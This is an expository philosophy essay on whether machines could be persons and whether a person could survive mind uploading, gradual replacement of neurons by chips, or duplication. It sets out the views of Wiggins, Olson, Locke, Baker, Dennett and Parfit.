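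On this definition a robot isn't a person however well it reasons, because it isn't an animal. The constraint argument is irrelevant here, since the definition would exclude the robot even if silicon could do everything a brain does. An intelligent animal that chemists assembled from molecules might still qualify. It is unclear whether a machine that fed and repaired itself would be a person on Wiggins's definition, because biologists have never had to decide whether it would be an animal. Olson finds it rather implausible to build "animal" into the meaning of "person". The alien that keeps its promises suggests why, since few people who had made friends with it would stop regarding it as a person on learning that it didn't count as an animal.

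### Making a person and preserving one

Transhumanists hope that people will one day escape ageing and death by uploading, which means transferring the information in a brain to a computer. Olson points out in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that this requires both that a person could exist in a computer and that one of us could become that person. The first could be true without the second, just as there might be gods even if none of us could become one.

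Preserving a person may require far more detail than making one. Any new person would need to be able to remember, but preserving a woman called Anna may also require keeping her memory of her brother's wedding and her dislike of his wife. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit into less than a gigabyte. Given a living egg cell, a womb and years of upbringing, a genome is enough to produce a person, but it doesn't determine which person, since identical twins have almost the same genome. Recording a single bit for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take more than 12 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much. Nobody knows how much of this detail a person's survival requires. In a discussion published by Biola University, Baker likewise says that what makes someone a particular person must be "more fine-grained" than the property of being a person.

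Locke thought that a person extends as far back as their consciousness of past actions. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the example of an old general. The general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's standard, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Most of Locke's successors therefore require only psychological continuity, a chain in which each stage of a person's mental life resembles the one before and causally depends on it.

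Even a perfect record might only be enough to make a replica. Olson imagines that two societies own the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, because it would be cruel to interrogate Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. Both would have to program a computer in the same way, so it is hard to see how one could get a replica and the other the original.

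If animalism is true, our survival does not depend on preserving the details of our minds. A human animal can survive losing all its mental abilities, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) notes that such an animal would still be one of us. Preserving Anna would then mean keeping a particular organism alive, and no amount of information about her brain could replace that organism.

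### Replacing Anna's neurons

Suppose a surgeon replaces Anna's neurons one at a time with working chips, which may never be possible. Dennett's conditions for being a person imply that the patient is still a person afterwards if she reasons, talks and answers for her actions as before. But they don't determine whether that person is Anna.

If chips gradually replaced Anna's brain, Locke would say she was still the same person, provided the same consciousness continued. He thought the turnover of particles in our bodies already shows that a person can survive a change of substance. But if her experience faded as the chips went in, as Searle suggested, the Anna who could be happy or miserable would be gone, even though her body kept talking. An essay in Nautilus warns that people who enhance their brains may likewise end their own lives without knowing it.

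Baker thinks Anna can survive with a wholly bionic brain, and that she would remain a human person because a human body constituted her at the start. Anna survives if the first-person perspective at the end is the same as the one at the beginning. But Baker doubts that anyone can state an informative test for this, so her view would not help a surgeon find out whether the operation had preserved Anna. In another contribution to the Biola University discussion, Baker calls a person's identity over time a "brute fact".

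Olson thinks that no animal has inorganic parts, so someone with an artificial leg is a smaller animal with a leg attached. Anna would therefore lose a little of herself each time a neuron was replaced. Once all her neurons had been replaced, she would be a living body without a brain, connected to a device that talked as she used to. She might still exist, if a body can go on living when a machine controls its breathing and heartbeat, but the device would do the thinking. If the surgeon then replaced the rest of her body, no animal would be left and Anna would no longer exist.

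Wiggins's account also suggests that a person could not be made of different materials, because it makes a person's survival depend on an animal's. To avoid this conclusion, an animalist would have to accept that artificial parts can belong to an organism when they perform the functions of living ones.

### A newly built machine

Building a new machine raises no question about whether an existing person survives, so the accounts that define persons by their capacities are most permissive in this case. Locke's account counts the machine as a person if it can think about its past and future and be happy or miserable. Baker requires it to have a first-person perspective, and Dennett requires it to come close enough to meeting his six conditions. Olson could accept it as a person of a different kind from us. Only Wiggins's definition excludes the machine from the outset, unless it is also an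 animal.

The constraint argument matters most here because it bears directly on whether any machine could have the capacities a person needs. But its defenders have to show that few systems can reason, reflect and take responsibility for their actions, which is harder than showing that few can do everything a brain does.

A manufacturer could also give the machine memories. Locke couldn't rule out that a thinking being might seem to remember doing something that someone else had done, and he relied on God's goodness to prevent anyone from being punished for such a mistake. If a manufacturer installed the memory of a bank robbery, Locke's account would seem to make the machine guilty of it. His successors can avoid this by requiring that the robbery caused the memory in the normal way, but they then have to say which ways are normal for a machine.

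It is also unclear whether the person would be the computer itself or something that runs on it, as a program does. Olson argues that anyone who believes in uploading has to choose the second view, because an uploaded person existed before she was in the computer and so can't be the computer. If the right program could also turn the computer itself into a person, there would be two people in one machine, each seeming to remember the same life, and neither could tell which she was. In the case of a newly built machine, if the person is the computer, scrapping the hardware ends her life even if someone has moved the program elsewhere.

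### Two copies of one brain

Suppose a scan destroys Anna's brain and technicians use the record to build two silicon copies. Both wake up believing they are Anna. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, each of them is Anna, which means they must also be identical to each other. But they are two people, who may go on to live in different cities.

The usual remedy is to say that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Anna would then survive if the technicians made one copy and cease to exist if they made two. Olson objects that this rule is arbitrary, because making the second copy has no effect on the first. The rule also implies that a harmless scan could be fatal. If someone copied Anna's brain while leaving it intact, there would again be two continuations, and neither would be Anna. Olson adds that, for all he knows, someone is scanning him now, and he could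 cease to exist without anyone noticing.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted that neither continuation would be the original person, but thought this mattered much less than people suppose. He thought people have reason to care instead that their memories, plans and character continue, and two copies would continue Anna's as well as one would.

Baker imagines a scientist who makes 100 duplicates of her overnight. Each has her own relation to her own body, so they are all different people, and at most one of the people who wake up is Baker. She insists that there is a fact about which one it is, even if nobody, including her, can discover it. This avoids the contradiction but gives no way to decide which of Anna's copies, if either, is married to Anna's husband or owes money on her house. Dennett's conditions count both copies as persons if they count one, but they don't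 help decide that either.

An animalist would say that neither copy is Anna, because neither is the animal she was. If the scan was harmless, Anna is still the woman on the table.

Olson points out that these difficulties would also arise if a *Star Trek* teleporter built two captains out of flesh and blood, so they don't come from using silicon. The constraint argument therefore can't resolve them, since two living copies with exactly Anna's biology would have the same competing claims to her life.
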